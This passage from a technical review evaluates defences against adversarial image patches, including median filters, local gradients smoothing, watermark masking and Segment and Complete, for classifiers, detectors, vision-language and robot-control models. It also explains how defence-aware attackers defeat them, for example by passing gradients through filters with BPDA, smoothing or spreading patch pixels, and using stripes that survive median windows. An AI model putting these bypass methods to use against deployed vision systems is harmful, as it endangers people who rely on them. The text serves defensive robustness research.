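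| w | Patch pixels whose window is all patch | Patch pixels whose window is mostly clean | Widest square erased | Widest long bar erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 0.1% | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.3% | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 83% | 0.4% | 4 | 3 |
| 15 | 63% | 2% | 10 | 7 |
| 31 | 30% | 8% | 21 | 15 |
| 67 | under 0.1% | 39% | 47 | 33 |
| 95 | 0% | 100% | 67 | 47 |

At w = 31, the filter erases bars up to 15 pixels wide, enough to remove an animal's legs or the lettering on a sign. But for 92% of the patch's pixels, most of the window still lies inside the patch, so enlarging the window up to that size removes very little of the patch. A larger window helps by disrupting coarser patterns inside the patch, but it also damages details of the same size elsewhere in the picture.

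Even a small window usually lowers accuracy on unattacked images. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, a 3 × 3 median filter reduced accuracy on unattacked ImageNet photographs from 75.6% to 70.6%. According to Kurakin and colleagues, Berdibekov, the competition entrant who used a 2 × 2 filter, reported no loss of clean accuracy and suggested that many ImageNet pictures may already have gone through a median filter. But Xu and colleagues measured a loss of about four percentage points with a window of the same size, which suggests that Berdibekov's result is not general.

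The right window size also depends on how large the patch appears in the image. The patch of Thys and colleagues was about 40 cm wide. If it spans 100 pixels, a 3 × 3 window covers a 1.2 cm width of the pattern. If the wearer is farther away and the patch spans only 20 pixels, the same window covers 6 cm. A fixed filter therefore disrupts coarser parts of the pattern at a distance, but it also removes coarser detail from the person, who spans fewer pixels too.

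Some defences try to escape the trade-off by combining several windows. Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, argue that a fixed median filter cannot adapt to a structured patch and risks blurring important detail when applied strongly. Their defence calculates results for windows of 3, 5 and 7 pixels and, at each pixel, gives most weight to the result that best fits its surroundings. But the smallest patches they tested cover 1% of the image, which is 30 pixels wide on a 299 × 299 image. At the centre of such a patch, a window would have to be 43 pixels wide for clean pixels to be in the majority. A plain median filter with a window of 7 could disrupt the pattern but not recover the image behind it. The weighting does not solve this, because within each window it favours pixels similar in colour to the centre pixel, and inside a patch those pixels are the attacker's.

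Another refinement changes the shape of the window. *Amoeba Techniques for Shape and Texture Analysis* describes windows that spread mainly across pixels of similar brightness, which greatly reduces the rounding of corners. These windows would preserve more of the object, but because they stop at strong edges, they would also leave the patch's outline sharper than an ordinary filter would.

An attacker who knows w can also adapt the pattern to it. Straight stripes survive one pass if they are wider than half the window, so with w = 7, stripes four pixels wide are enough, and a 67-pixel patch has room for sixteen of them. The defender cannot change the size of the real object's details, which the scene determines.

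## Accuracy of spatial smoothing against unaware and aware attackers

The calculations suggest that a small median window restores almost none of the image under a patch but can disrupt a pattern that depends on exact pixel values. If so, the filter should work well against an attacker who ignores it and badly against one who designs the pattern to survive it. Tests on classifiers and object detectors confirm this, and the difference is large.

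### Classifiers facing an unaware attacker

*Local Gradients Smoothing* contains detailed results from 2018 for an Inception-v3 classifier on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The attack, LaVAN, used a separate patch for each image, placed at a random position near the border. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. JPEG compression discards fine detail in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and discards more at lower quality settings.

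| Defence | No attack | 42 × 42 patch (2% of image) | 52 × 52 patch (3%) | 60 × 60 patch (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Median filter, w = 3 | 70.6 | 63.9 | 62.2 | 59.8 |
| Gaussian blur, w = 5 | 61.8 | 59.5 | 57.7 | 55.3 |
| Bilateral filter, w = 5 | 65.7 | 61.5 | 58.7 | 55.6 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.0 | 45.0 | 33.7 | 22.0 |
| Bit-depth reduction to 3 bits | 72.8 | 13.4 | 3.9 | 1.3 |

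A useful summary of such figures is the share of the lost accuracy that a defence recovers:

recovered share = (defended accuracy under attack − undefended accuracy under attack) / (undefended clean accuracy − undefended accuracy under attack)

The median filter recovers 82% of the accuracy lost to the smallest patch and 79% of that lost to the largest, where 100% would restore accuracy to the undefended clean level. It lowers accuracy by five points on clean images and raises it by 53 points on images with a 42 × 42 patch. Against this attacker, it therefore raises overall accuracy if more than about 9% of incoming images carry such a patch.

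The filter seems to have achieved this by disturbing the patch's pattern. It cannot have restored the picture, because for 91% of the pixels in a 42 × 42 patch, a 3 × 3 window contains only patch pixels. The results for Gaussian blur also point to disturbance of the pattern. Inside the patch, the blur only mixes the attacker's values with one another, yet accuracy with the smallest patch was just two points lower than on clean images. The median filter's lead over Gaussian blur comes mainly from doing less damage to clean images, and its smaller window may account for part of that.

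The bilateral filter did almost as well, perhaps because its brightness tolerance was wider than in the earlier calculation, where it left an isolated bright pixel unchanged. Bit-depth reduction failed almost completely, as expected against such large changes in brightness.

These conditions favour any filter, because a LaVAN patch made for one image in one position is easily disrupted. *Local Gradients Smoothing* also includes a harder test with the original adversarial patch, which an attacker optimises over many images and positions. The test used a 95 × 95 pixel patch, covering about 10% of the image, and 1,000 patched images that the classifier had labelled "toaster" with at least 90% confidence, so the undefended accuracy was 0%. The median filter raised accuracy to 49.1% and JPEG compression raised it to 45%, while bit-depth reduction left it at 0%. The paper's own method, which dampens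 only the regions with the sharpest changes in brightness, reached 90.5%.

That last figure is well above the 75.6% that the undefended classifier scores on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the 1,000 images must have been easier than average. The median filter's 49.1% is therefore worse than it looks next to its 63.9% against LaVAN. The patch cannot have hidden the main object in many of the images, or no filter could have reached 90.5%. More likely, the patch kept much of its effect after filtering. It was larger than the LaVAN patches and probably depended less on exact pixel values.

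### How an attacker computes gradients through a median filter

An aware attacker needs to know how each patch pixel affects the filter and the model together. A median filter is easy to plan for because it involves no randomness. The same patch on the same background always produces the same output, so the attacker can test any pattern in advance.

Let z be the filtered image and L the loss that the attacker wants to raise. With an odd window, every value that the filter puts out is a copy of one value in the window. If m(i) is the position from which the filter copied the value at position i, then the gradient for pixel j of the unfiltered image is

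∂L/∂x_j = Σ ∂L/∂z_i, summed over every i for which m(i) = j

In words, the attacker adds up the gradients at every place the filter copied that pixel to. In the earlier 3 × 3 example, the filter replaced the 0.95 in the centre with the 0.23 to its left. Slightly raising the 0.23 therefore raises the central output, while slightly changing the 0.95 has no effect on it. If the filter didn't copy a pixel anywhere, the pixel's gradient is zero and the attacker learns nothing about how to change it.

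Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced, avoids this problem. The attacker filters the patched image with the real defence, runs the model on the result and computes the gradient at the filtered image. On the way back, the attacker pretends that the filter did nothing and applies that gradient directly to the unfiltered patch:

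∂L/∂x_j ≈ ∂L/∂z_j

The attacker then changes the patch by a small step and starts again. The approximation is reasonable when D(x) ≈ x, meaning the defence returns an image close to its input. A median filter with a small window usually does this, since it has to leave clean images recognisable.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on the patch. Where brightness changes at a steady rate, each pixel is already the median of its window, so BPDA gives the exact gradient. In a patch of independent random values, the centre pixel is the median of a 3 × 3 window only one time in nine, so BPDA usually attributes the effect to the wrong pixel. Neighbouring pixels often affect a model in similar ways, which limits the harm. The errors may slow the search, but the attacker always measures success with the real filter in place, so a poor approximation can make a defence look stronger than it is,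 but never weaker.

Keeping the window size secret offers little extra protection. Straight stripes four pixels wide survive one pass of a median filter with a window of 3, 5 or 7, so an attacker who prepares for the largest plausible window may also be prepared for the smaller ones. An attacker could also average gradients over several window sizes, as Expectation over Transformation does for changes of angle and scale.

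### Classifiers facing an aware attacker

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the median filter soon after Xu and colleagues had proposed it as part of feature squeezing. They did not test patches. Their attacks could change any pixel in the image, and they measured the total change by its L2 norm. They made the filter part of the model under attack, then searched for the smallest change that still caused an error after filtering. The optimiser minimised

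‖x′ − x‖² + c · J

where x′ is the altered image, J is a penalty that pushes the model away from the right answer and c sets the balance between the two. The tests used images that the model had classified correctly, from random samples of 100 handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) and 100 small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The attack succeeded on every image with every median filter that He and colleagues tried. The table shows how large a change it needed on average.

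| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter, 2 × 2 | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 1.29 | not reported |
| Median filter, 5 × 5 | 0.61 | not reported |
| Bit-depth reduction, strongest setting tested | 3.86 (1 bit) | 0.945 (3 bits) |

Of the median filters in the table, only the 2 × 2 filter on MNIST made the attacker's task harder, and only by 14%. The 5 × 5 filter made it much easier. A window of that size erases lines up to two pixels wide, so it had probably removed much of each digit before the attacker changed anything. Bit-depth reduction forced the attacker to make changes about three to four times as large. Yet bit-depth reduction is the weaker defence against unaware patch attackers, so a good score in an unaware test is poor evidence that a defence will resist an attacker who plans for it.

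He and colleagues also attacked the full feature-squeezing detector and found it not much stronger than bit-depth reduction alone.

On a 299 × 299 colour image, the attacks of He and colleagues could change all 268,203 values, whereas an attacker using a 42 × 42 patch can change only 5,292. *Local Gradients Smoothing* gives this smaller search space as a reason why BPDA should have more difficulty with patches. However, a patch attacker does not need to keep the changes small.

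The same paper tests this with LaVAN patches of 42 × 42 pixels on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images, using BPDA against each defence. Attack success rates were 88% with no defence, 83% with bit-depth reduction, 75% with the median filter and 73.3% with JPEG compression. The paper's own method reduced the rate to 18%. The smaller search space may have helped the median filter a little.

An attack counts as successful in this test when the classifier gives the wrong label that the attacker chose. Accuracy with the median filter was therefore at most 25%, compared with 63.9% when the attacker ignored the filter. The filter's recovered share, measured as before, falls from 82% to at most about 22%.

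### Object detectors under both kinds of attack

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they measured the same defences against both kinds of attacker on the same scale. They tested Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then labels each one, on 1,000 photographs from COCO and 1,000 overhead images from xView. They averaged each result over three rounds, with new random patch positions in each. The spatial smoothing baseline was a filter with w = 3, and JPEG compression ran at quality 50. The aware attacker used BPDA against both of these defences and against local gradients smoothing, assuming that each defence returns roughly the image it receives.

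The comparison includes two other methods. Adversarial training changes the detector itself, so an attacker has no separate filter to plan for, and the unaware and aware attacks are the same. Segment and Complete, the method Liu and colleagues propose, uses a trained network to find the patch and then blacks it out. The table gives mAP in per cent on COCO.

| Defence | Clean | Unaware, 75 × 75 | Unaware, 100 × 100 | Unaware, 125 × 125 | Aware, 75 × 75 | Aware, 100 × 100 | Aware, 125 × 125 |
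|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 19.8 | 14.4 | 9.9 | 19.8 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 23.5 | 18.6 | 13.9 | 23.5 | 18.6 | 13.9 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 39.7 | 37.2 | 33.3 | 22.8 | 18.0 | 13.4 |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 34.3 | 23.2 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 42.7 | 36.8 | 35.2 | 32.8 | 20.8 | 15.9 | 12.2 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.7 | 45.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 39.2 |

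The xView results follow the same layout, with smaller patches.

| Defence | Clean | Unaware, 50 × 50 | Unaware, 75 × 75 | Unaware, 100 × 100 | Aware, 50 × 50 | Aware, 75 × 75 | Aware, 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial training | 22.2 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| JPEG compression | 23.3 | 19.3 | 17.8 | 15.9 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
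| Spatial smoothing | 21.8 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 19.1 | 11.9 | 10.9 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Segment and Complete | 27.2 | 25.3 | 23.6 | 23.2 | 24.4 | 23.0 | 22.1 |

Against an unaware attacker with a 100 × 100 patch on COCO, smoothing raises mAP from 14.4 to 38.1. Against an attacker who accounts for the smoothing, mAP is 17.5. The next table gives the share of lost mAP that smoothing recovers for each result.

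| Images and patch size | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, 75 × 75 | 71% | 12% |
| COCO, 100 × 100 | 68% | 9% |
| COCO, 125 × 125 | 62% | 9% |
| xView, 50 × 50 | 41% | 14% |
| xView, 75 × 75 | 35% | 4% |
| xView, 100 × 100 | 32% | 5% |

Some of the remaining gains are too small to distinguish from chance. On xView with a 75 × 75 patch, smoothing adds 0.8 points against the aware attacker, but the scores have standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6 points between rounds.

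Without an attack, the filter also lowers mAP more on xView (by 5.4 points, a relative drop of about 20%) than on COCO (by 3.0 points, about 6%). Vehicles and small buildings seen from above often span only a few pixels, so a 3 × 3 window probably removes more of what the detector needs.

These losses matter because the gain against an aware attacker is small. With 100 × 100 patches on COCO, smoothing lowers mAP by 3.0 points on clean images and raises it by 3.1 against the aware attacker, so it helps overall only if more than about half of all images carry a patch. That threshold is about 82% on xView, and 11% against an unaware attacker on COCO. These are rough estimates, because mAP over a mixed set of images is not exactly the average of the clean and attacked scores.

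The tables do not support a general ranking of simple filters. In the LaVAN tests on ImageNet, the median filter did far better than JPEG compression. On COCO the two score almost the same, and on xView JPEG compression scores higher in every column. Local gradients smoothing outperformed the median filter on classifiers but scores below it in every column here. The differences shrink when the attacker plans for the defence. With 100 × 100 patches on COCO, all three methods then score between 15.9 and 18.0.

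Adversarial training scores 18.6 in that test, roughly the same as smoothing given the variation between rounds, but it lowers clean mAP by nearly nine points. It might have done better with more training, but Liu and colleagues stopped after ten passes through the data because each took up to 32 hours on ten graphics processors.

The scores for smoothing against aware attackers may be too high. Liu and colleagues tried three different attacks on their own defence and reported results for the strongest, but describe only the BPDA attack for smoothing. An attacker could also use the exact gradient of the median filter, or start from a smooth pattern on which BPDA is more accurate. Smoothing is already within about three points of the undefended detector on COCO, and a stronger attack could push it below the undefended score. The filter removes detail from the whole scene, so a patch that survived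 it intact could leave the detector worse off than with no defence.

### Printed patches

Liu and colleagues also tested the defences on APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs showing 60 printed patches in real surroundings. They used the 138 photographs in the development set, which show six of the patches. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported an object of the attacker's chosen class with a confidence above 0.30, and the object's box had an intersection over union with the patch of at least 0.10.

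The undefended detector made this error in 7.97% of the photographs. Segment and Complete reduced the rate to 2.17%, lower than smoothing or any other defence compared. These rates correspond to only 11 and 3 photographs, and a single photograph changes the rate by 0.7 points. Adversarial training did slightly worse than no defence. The test is too small to show how well smoothing works on printed patches.

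The undefended rate was low partly because the attackers had made the patches for three other detectors. The definition of success also excludes real objects that a patch causes the detector to miss. APRICOT measures performance only against unaware attackers, because the photographs already existed and the patches could not have been adapted to any of the defences.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

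Researchers who compare patch defences now often leave out the whole-image median filter. None of the eleven representative defences that Zheng and colleagues selected for their 2025 benchmark is a plain filter over the whole image. They state that denoising is less effective against patches because the attacker can change the pixels without limit.

Papers that introduce new attacks still use the filter as one of several quick checks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes median blur among its simple image-processing defences. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tests spatial smoothing, defined as a median blur, but the attack's infrared pattern covers an entire traffic sign rather than a confined patch.

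Tests have also extended to models that answer questions about an image or describe it in words. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked such models with access only to the text they return. The method divides the image into 49 squares, hides each in turn to find the ones that affect the answer most, and puts optimised noise on up to four of them. The score is the similarity between the model's answer and the attacker's target text, so a lower score is better for the defender.

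"Simple smoothing", a defence whose filter Ai and colleagues do not specify, had a modest effect. On ImageNet pictures, it lowered the average score from 0.835 to 0.748 for BLIP-2, from 0.859 to 0.756 for MiniGPT-4 and from 0.831 to 0.772 for LLaVA-1.5. Unattacked images score about 0.45, because even unrelated texts have some measured similarity. Relative to this baseline, smoothing removed between 15% and 26% of the attack's effect.

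Ai and colleagues conclude that their attack withstands the defence, but the average scores leave some doubt. The attack normally keeps searching until the score passes 0.8, and with smoothing all three averages are below that level. The averages do not show how many individual attacks still reached it. In most of their experiments, the attacker could also change each pixel by at most 16 steps out of 255, so the patterns were much fainter than the patches in the other tests.

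The test applied defences to images the attacker had already finished. In practice, an attacker who can only submit images and read the answers may adapt to a filter without knowing it exists. If the filter is part of the system, every answer reflects its effect, so the attacker's search will favour noise that survives it.

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into commands for a robot arm. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested JPEG compression and Gaussian blur separately on each patched camera frame, and neither was enough to suppress the attack. It did not include a median filter among these defences. The paper also reports that a printed patch 18 cm wide, mounted in the workspace, made a real robot arm handle the wrong objects and fail its tasks.

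*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for a robot-control model called OpenVLA. The system looks for a suspicious region of the image and chooses one of nine treatments for it, including a 7 × 7 median filter applied only to that region. Under the main attack, the robot completed none of its simulated tasks without the defence and 52.9% with the full system. The paper does not report a separate score for the median filter, and its tests used patches made in advance.

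None of these tests on vision-language and robot-control models used a whole-image median filter against a patch designed to survive it, though two other papers from 2026 come close. *DRIFT* (2026) tests JPEG compression against a patch attack on robot-control models. At quality 50, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the attacker ignored the compression and 28.7% of the time when the attacker included it in the optimisation. The higher rate was still well below the rate with no defence, so compression lost less of its effect here than smoothing did in the detector tests.

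Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested a median filter against both kinds of attacker, but with faint noise over the whole image rather than a patch. They attacked agents that control simulated robots by learning to predict how their surroundings will change. When the attacker ignored the defences, median filtering and JPEG compression recovered the most performance, ahead of adding random noise to the image. But these two methods lost more of that benefit than random noise did when the attacker planned for them, using BPDA and averaging over random variations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to both methods being fixed transformations that an attacker can model.

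The benefit also depended on the robot's task. Preprocessing helped most when an arm had to slide a plate, since the plate, table and goal remain recognisable after some loss of detail. It helped least when a cart had to balance an upright pole. The controller needs the pole's exact angle, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the defences blurred the thin lines it relies on.

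## Treating only the suspected region

A whole-image filter has to be gentle, because whatever it does to the patch it also does to the object. Most later defences get around this limit by localisation, which means estimating which pixels belong to the patch. If M̂ is the estimated patch mask and T is some treatment, the model receives

D(x) = (1 − M̂) ⊙ x + M̂ ⊙ T(x)

A median filter over the whole image is the special case in which the mask M̂ is 1 everywhere. If the mask is accurate, T can erase everything in the region, and several methods paint it black. An inaccurate mask leaves part of the patch in place or destroys part of the object. An attacker who knows about the defence can also try to keep it from locating the patch, because a patch it misses reaches the model unchanged.

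### Local gradients smoothing

The method introduced in *Local Gradients Smoothing* looks for places where brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next, on the assumption that patches concentrate such changes. It has four steps:

1. Compute the size of the brightness change at every pixel, √[(∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²], where a and b are the horizontal and vertical directions.
2. Rescale the resulting map so that its smallest value is 0 and its largest is 1. Call the rescaled map g.
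3. Divide the map into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels. Keep g in blocks where its average exceeds 0.1, and set it to 0 everywhere else.
4. Multiply each pixel by 1 − λg, where λ sets the strength of the treatment and λg cannot exceed 1.

Despite its name, the method darkens flagged pixels instead of averaging them with their neighbours. At λ = 2.3, the strongest setting tested, a flagged pixel with brightness 0.8 and g = 0.3 drops to 0.8 × (1 − 2.3 × 0.3), or about 0.25. Any flagged pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black at this setting.

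Treating only the suspected region worked better than any whole-image filter against the LaVAN patches described earlier, which the attacker made without taking the defence into account. Accuracy was 70.9% with a 42 × 42 patch and 69.4% with a 60 × 60 patch, compared with 63.9% and 59.8% for the median filter. The recovered share was 93% for the smaller patch and 92% for the larger. Accuracy on clean images was 71.1%, about the same as with the median filter. Lowering λ to 1.5 raised clean accuracy to 72.7% but reduced accuracy with the largest patch to 55.7%.

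The method still damages clean images because real scenes contain sharp edges too. It also depends on the patch being noisy. A smooth ramp from black to white across 67 pixels changes by only 0.015 per pixel. Even if the strongest edge elsewhere in the image were only 0.6, g inside the ramp would be about 0.025. This is far below the threshold of 0.1, so the defence would leave the ramp unchanged.

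### Digital watermarking

Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, treated the patch as an unwanted watermark and looked for it by its influence on the classifier. The defence computes a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each pixel affects the predicted class. It selects the pixels above a threshold, closes small gaps between them, ignores regions below a minimum area and blanks out the rest. Hayes reasoned that influential pixels are spread thinly in a natural photograph but packed together in a patch.

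On a VGG-19 classifier, the defence corrected 98% of successful LaVAN attacks that covered 2% of the image and aimed for a chosen wrong label with 90% confidence. It corrected 67% when the patch covered 10%, and 15% when it covered 25%. It did worse against weaker attacks that stopped as soon as the label changed, correcting only 63% even at the smallest patch size, because a patch that only just changes the label shows up less strongly in the saliency map.

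On a clean image, the most influential region is often the object itself. Hayes found that the defence caused errors on 12% of clean images. *Local Gradients Smoothing* tested the defence with Inception-v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and measured a clean accuracy of 52.8%, against 75.6% without it. Accuracy was higher, at 67.7%, on images with a 42 × 42 patch, because the patch drew the mask away from the object.

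Hayes also tested the defence against an attacker who knew the method but had to estimate its thresholds. The attacker could often bypass it by spreading out the altered pixels. With 2% of the image's pixels altered, the defence corrected 91% of attacks when those pixels lay within a region covering 5% of the image, 30% when the region covered 25%, and 5% when they could lie anywhere. Hayes concluded that the defence worked as long as the attacker had to stay within a small area.

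### Attacks that account for the mask

A stronger attack overturned that conclusion. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) attacked both methods on ImageNet, using the same classifiers as the original tests. They restricted the attacker to patches in the corners of the image. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | Attacker | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
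|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradients smoothing | Unaware | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Local gradients smoothing | Aware | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Digital watermarking | Unaware | 56 | 49 | 45 |
| Digital watermarking | Aware | 13 | 8 | 5 |

Chiang and colleagues used BPDA against digital watermarking. *Local Gradients Smoothing* had already tried BPDA on its own method, where it succeeded only 18% of the time. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because that test counted only the attacker's chosen label, while Chiang and colleagues counted any wrong answer. BPDA is also a poor fit for local gradients smoothing, which turns much of a noisy patch black.

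Chiang and colleagues instead computed gradients through the darkening step itself. Leaving aside the cut-off, the derivative of the darkened image with respect to its own pixel j contains two parts:

∂x̂_j/∂x_j = (1 − λg_j) − λ x_j ∂g_j/∂x_j

The part on the right measures how a change to the pixel alters its own darkening, and similar terms link it to its neighbours. BPDA omits all these terms, so the attacker never learns that a smoother patch would get past the defence. The block threshold has no useful gradient, but Chiang and colleagues found that the darkening step supplied enough information without it. Zheng and colleagues later reported an even simpler method, adding a roughness penalty to the attacker's loss.

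Locating the patch with a fixed rule worked no better than smoothing once the attacker knew the rule, as in Liu and colleagues' detector tests.

### Segment and Complete

Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a trained network and then trained that network against attacks on itself. Their patch segmenter is a U-Net, a network that outputs one value for every pixel, here the estimated probability that the pixel belongs to a patch. They generated 55,000 attacked images, each with a 100 × 100 patch made to fool the object detector, and used 50,000 of them for training and the rest for validation. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy

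L = −Σ [ M log M̂ + (1 − M) log(1 − M̂) ]

summed over all pixels, where M is the true patch mask and M̂ is the network's output. A patch pixel adds 0.11 to the loss if the network gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the network gives it 0.1. In use, every pixel above 0.5 goes into the initial mask.

These examples train the segmenter to recognise patches aimed at the detector, but an attacker who knows about the segmenter will also try to hide the patch from it. Liu and colleagues therefore added self adversarial training. At each step they optimise a new patch to maximise L, then update the segmenter to find it, giving a weight of 0.7 to attacked images and 0.3 to clean ones. The trainer chooses where to put the patch, so the true mask is known without manual labelling. Training does not involve the detector, and the same segmenter also protected a second detector, SSD, without retraining.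 On COCO this stage took about eight hours on ten graphics processors, a quarter of the time needed for a single pass of adversarial training on the detector.

Shape completion then fills gaps in the initial mask. Suppose the patch is a square s pixels wide. The algorithm considers every s × s square in the image and counts the unmasked pixels inside it plus the masked pixels outside it. If the total is at most γs², where γ is the tolerated error as a share of the patch's area, the algorithm adds the whole square to the final mask.

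If the segmenter is wrong about no more than γs² pixels, the true patch is itself one of the squares that pass, so the final mask is guaranteed to cover all of it. For a 100 × 100 patch and γ = 0.1, the segmenter can be wrong about 1,000 pixels. Because of this tolerance, squares shifted by up to five pixels also pass even when the segmenter makes no mistakes, so the mask extends five pixels beyond each side of the patch.

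In practice the defender knows neither s nor the right γ. On COCO, the algorithm tries five widths between 25 and 125 pixels. It starts with γ = 0.1 and raises γ in up to 15 steps until at least one square passes. If none passes, it treats the image as having no patch.

This search weakens the guarantee. Suppose an attacker got the segmenter to mark exactly one 50 × 50 quarter of a 100 × 100 patch. A square 50 pixels wide would match perfectly, the search would stop at γ = 0.1, and nearly three-quarters of the patch would remain. It is unclear whether an attacker can produce such an error. Liu and colleagues tried passing gradients through the search, but in most settings this weakened the attack.

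The last step sets every masked pixel to black. If the patch is opaque, this removes only the extra margin of the original image, because the patch already covered the rest. Liu and colleagues note that a faint patch may leave some of the picture visible underneath, and suggest reconstructing the region as future work. They also suggest training the detector on images with random black blocks so that the blacked-out areas affect it less.

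The ablation adds the components one at a time and uses adaptive attacks that apply BPDA to the thresholds. The table gives mAP in per cent.

| Components | COCO, 75 × 75 | COCO, 100 × 100 | COCO, 125 × 125 | xView, 50 × 50 | xView, 75 × 75 | xView, 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.8 | 14.4 | 9.9 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Segmenter | 23.3 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 16.8 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
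| Segmenter with self adversarial training | 41.5 | 40.5 | 36.6 | 20.6 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| The same with shape completion | 43.6 | 44.0 | 39.2 | 24.4 | 23.0 | 22.1 |

On COCO, finding the patch helps little against an aware attacker unless the segmenter has also been trained to withstand attacks on itself. The plain segmenter is hardly better than spatial smoothing, which scored 17.5 against an aware attacker with a 100 × 100 patch. Self adversarial training adds 21.8 of the 29.6 points that the full defence gains at that size. On xView the gains are more even, and shape completion contributes the most against the largest patch.

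A trained segmenter may still miss patches unlike those in its training data. Zheng and colleagues tested Segment and Complete on person detectors, using patches that took no account of the defence. Averaged over eleven detectors, it raised average precision for people from 30.7% to 60.9%, while local gradients smoothing reached 71.6%, the reverse of the order that Liu and colleagues found. Against one kind of natural-looking patch, GNAP, it left average precision unchanged at 73.5%, and its masks hardly overlapped the patches at all. (GNAP is a weak attack, as the undefended score shows.)

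Zheng and colleagues then retrained the segmenter on a more varied collection of patches. Average precision against AdvCloak, a type of patch absent from the new collection, rose from 4.2% to 71.3%. The defence therefore depends heavily on the choice of training patches, which may also help explain why Zheng and colleagues found Segment and Complete easy to bypass with adaptive attacks, although Liu and colleagues had found it robust. Segment and Complete is also vulnerable to faint patches. *IAP* (2025), which optimises patches to be hard to notice, reports a 100% success rate against the defence, compared with at most 11.6% for the other attacks tested.

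Segment and Complete was the fastest of the nine methods that Zheng and colleagues timed in their benchmark, taking 44 milliseconds per image. Local gradients smoothing took 832 milliseconds, and PAD, which held up better against adaptive attacks, took about 32 seconds.

### Selective filters from 2025 and 2026

Local gradients smoothing compares only adjacent pixels, so it can miss a patch made of large blocks of colour. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that looks for unusually strong patterns at several scales. It uses a wavelet transform, which repeatedly halves the image's resolution and records the differences between neighbouring pixels each time. The defence applies Gaussian blur to regions where these differences exceed a threshold at any scale, then passes the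 image to an adversarially trained detector. Against adaptive attacks designed for it, the combination improved average precision by 21.73% over earlier defences. That gain includes the detector's contribution, so it does not measure localisation alone.

Filtered-ViT, the defence by Khanal and colleagues that combines median windows of 3, 5 and 7 pixels, does not draw a mask. It runs at every pixel i but varies its effect by giving each neighbour j a weight:

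w_ij ∝ exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/σ_c²) · exp(−‖p_i − p_j‖²/σ_p²) · (1 + λa_j)

Here x is a pixel's colour, p is its position and a_j is the model's attention to pixel j, scored from 0 to 1. The two exponentials work like the weights of a bilateral filter. For each window, this method finds the colour with the smallest weighted total distance to the colours in the window. Unlike a standard vector median filter, which must pick a colour already in the window, it can return one in between.

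The filtered image then goes through derandomised smoothing, with a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of small squares) as the classifier. Smoothed-ViT, the main comparison, does the same without the filter. Khanal and colleagues put LaVAN patches in the corners of ImageNet pictures and reported these percentages:

| Patches | Filtered-ViT, robust | Filtered-ViT, clean | Smoothed-ViT, robust | Smoothed-ViT, clean |
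|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1% | 53.2 | 85.1 | 43.8 | 77.8 |
| Two of 1% | 51.9 | 84.2 | 42.5 | 76.6 |
| Four of 1% | 46.3 | 79.8 | 31.2 | 63.3 |
| One of 2% | 46.7 | 77.4 | 40.1 | 74.3 |
| One of 4% | 36.7 | 67.5 | 35.3 | 64.7 |

The filter adds 15 points of robust accuracy against four small patches, but only 1.4 against one large patch of the same total area. This is expected, because its windows are at most seven pixels wide and can disturb a larger share of a small patch. Using only the 5 × 5 window lowered robust accuracy by 6.1 points, more than removing any other component did. The attention term is harder to justify, because it would give more weight to the pixels of a patch that attracts the model's attention, but removing it lowered robust accuracy by 3.4 points.

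"Robust accuracy" here requires the correct class to win the vote by a safety margin, so it is not comparable with the share of correct answers used in other tests. Clean accuracy should not depend on the patches, but it varies between 67.5% and 85.1%, and Khanal and colleagues give no clear reason. They report no attack that accounts for the filter, so these results apply only to attackers who are unaware of it.

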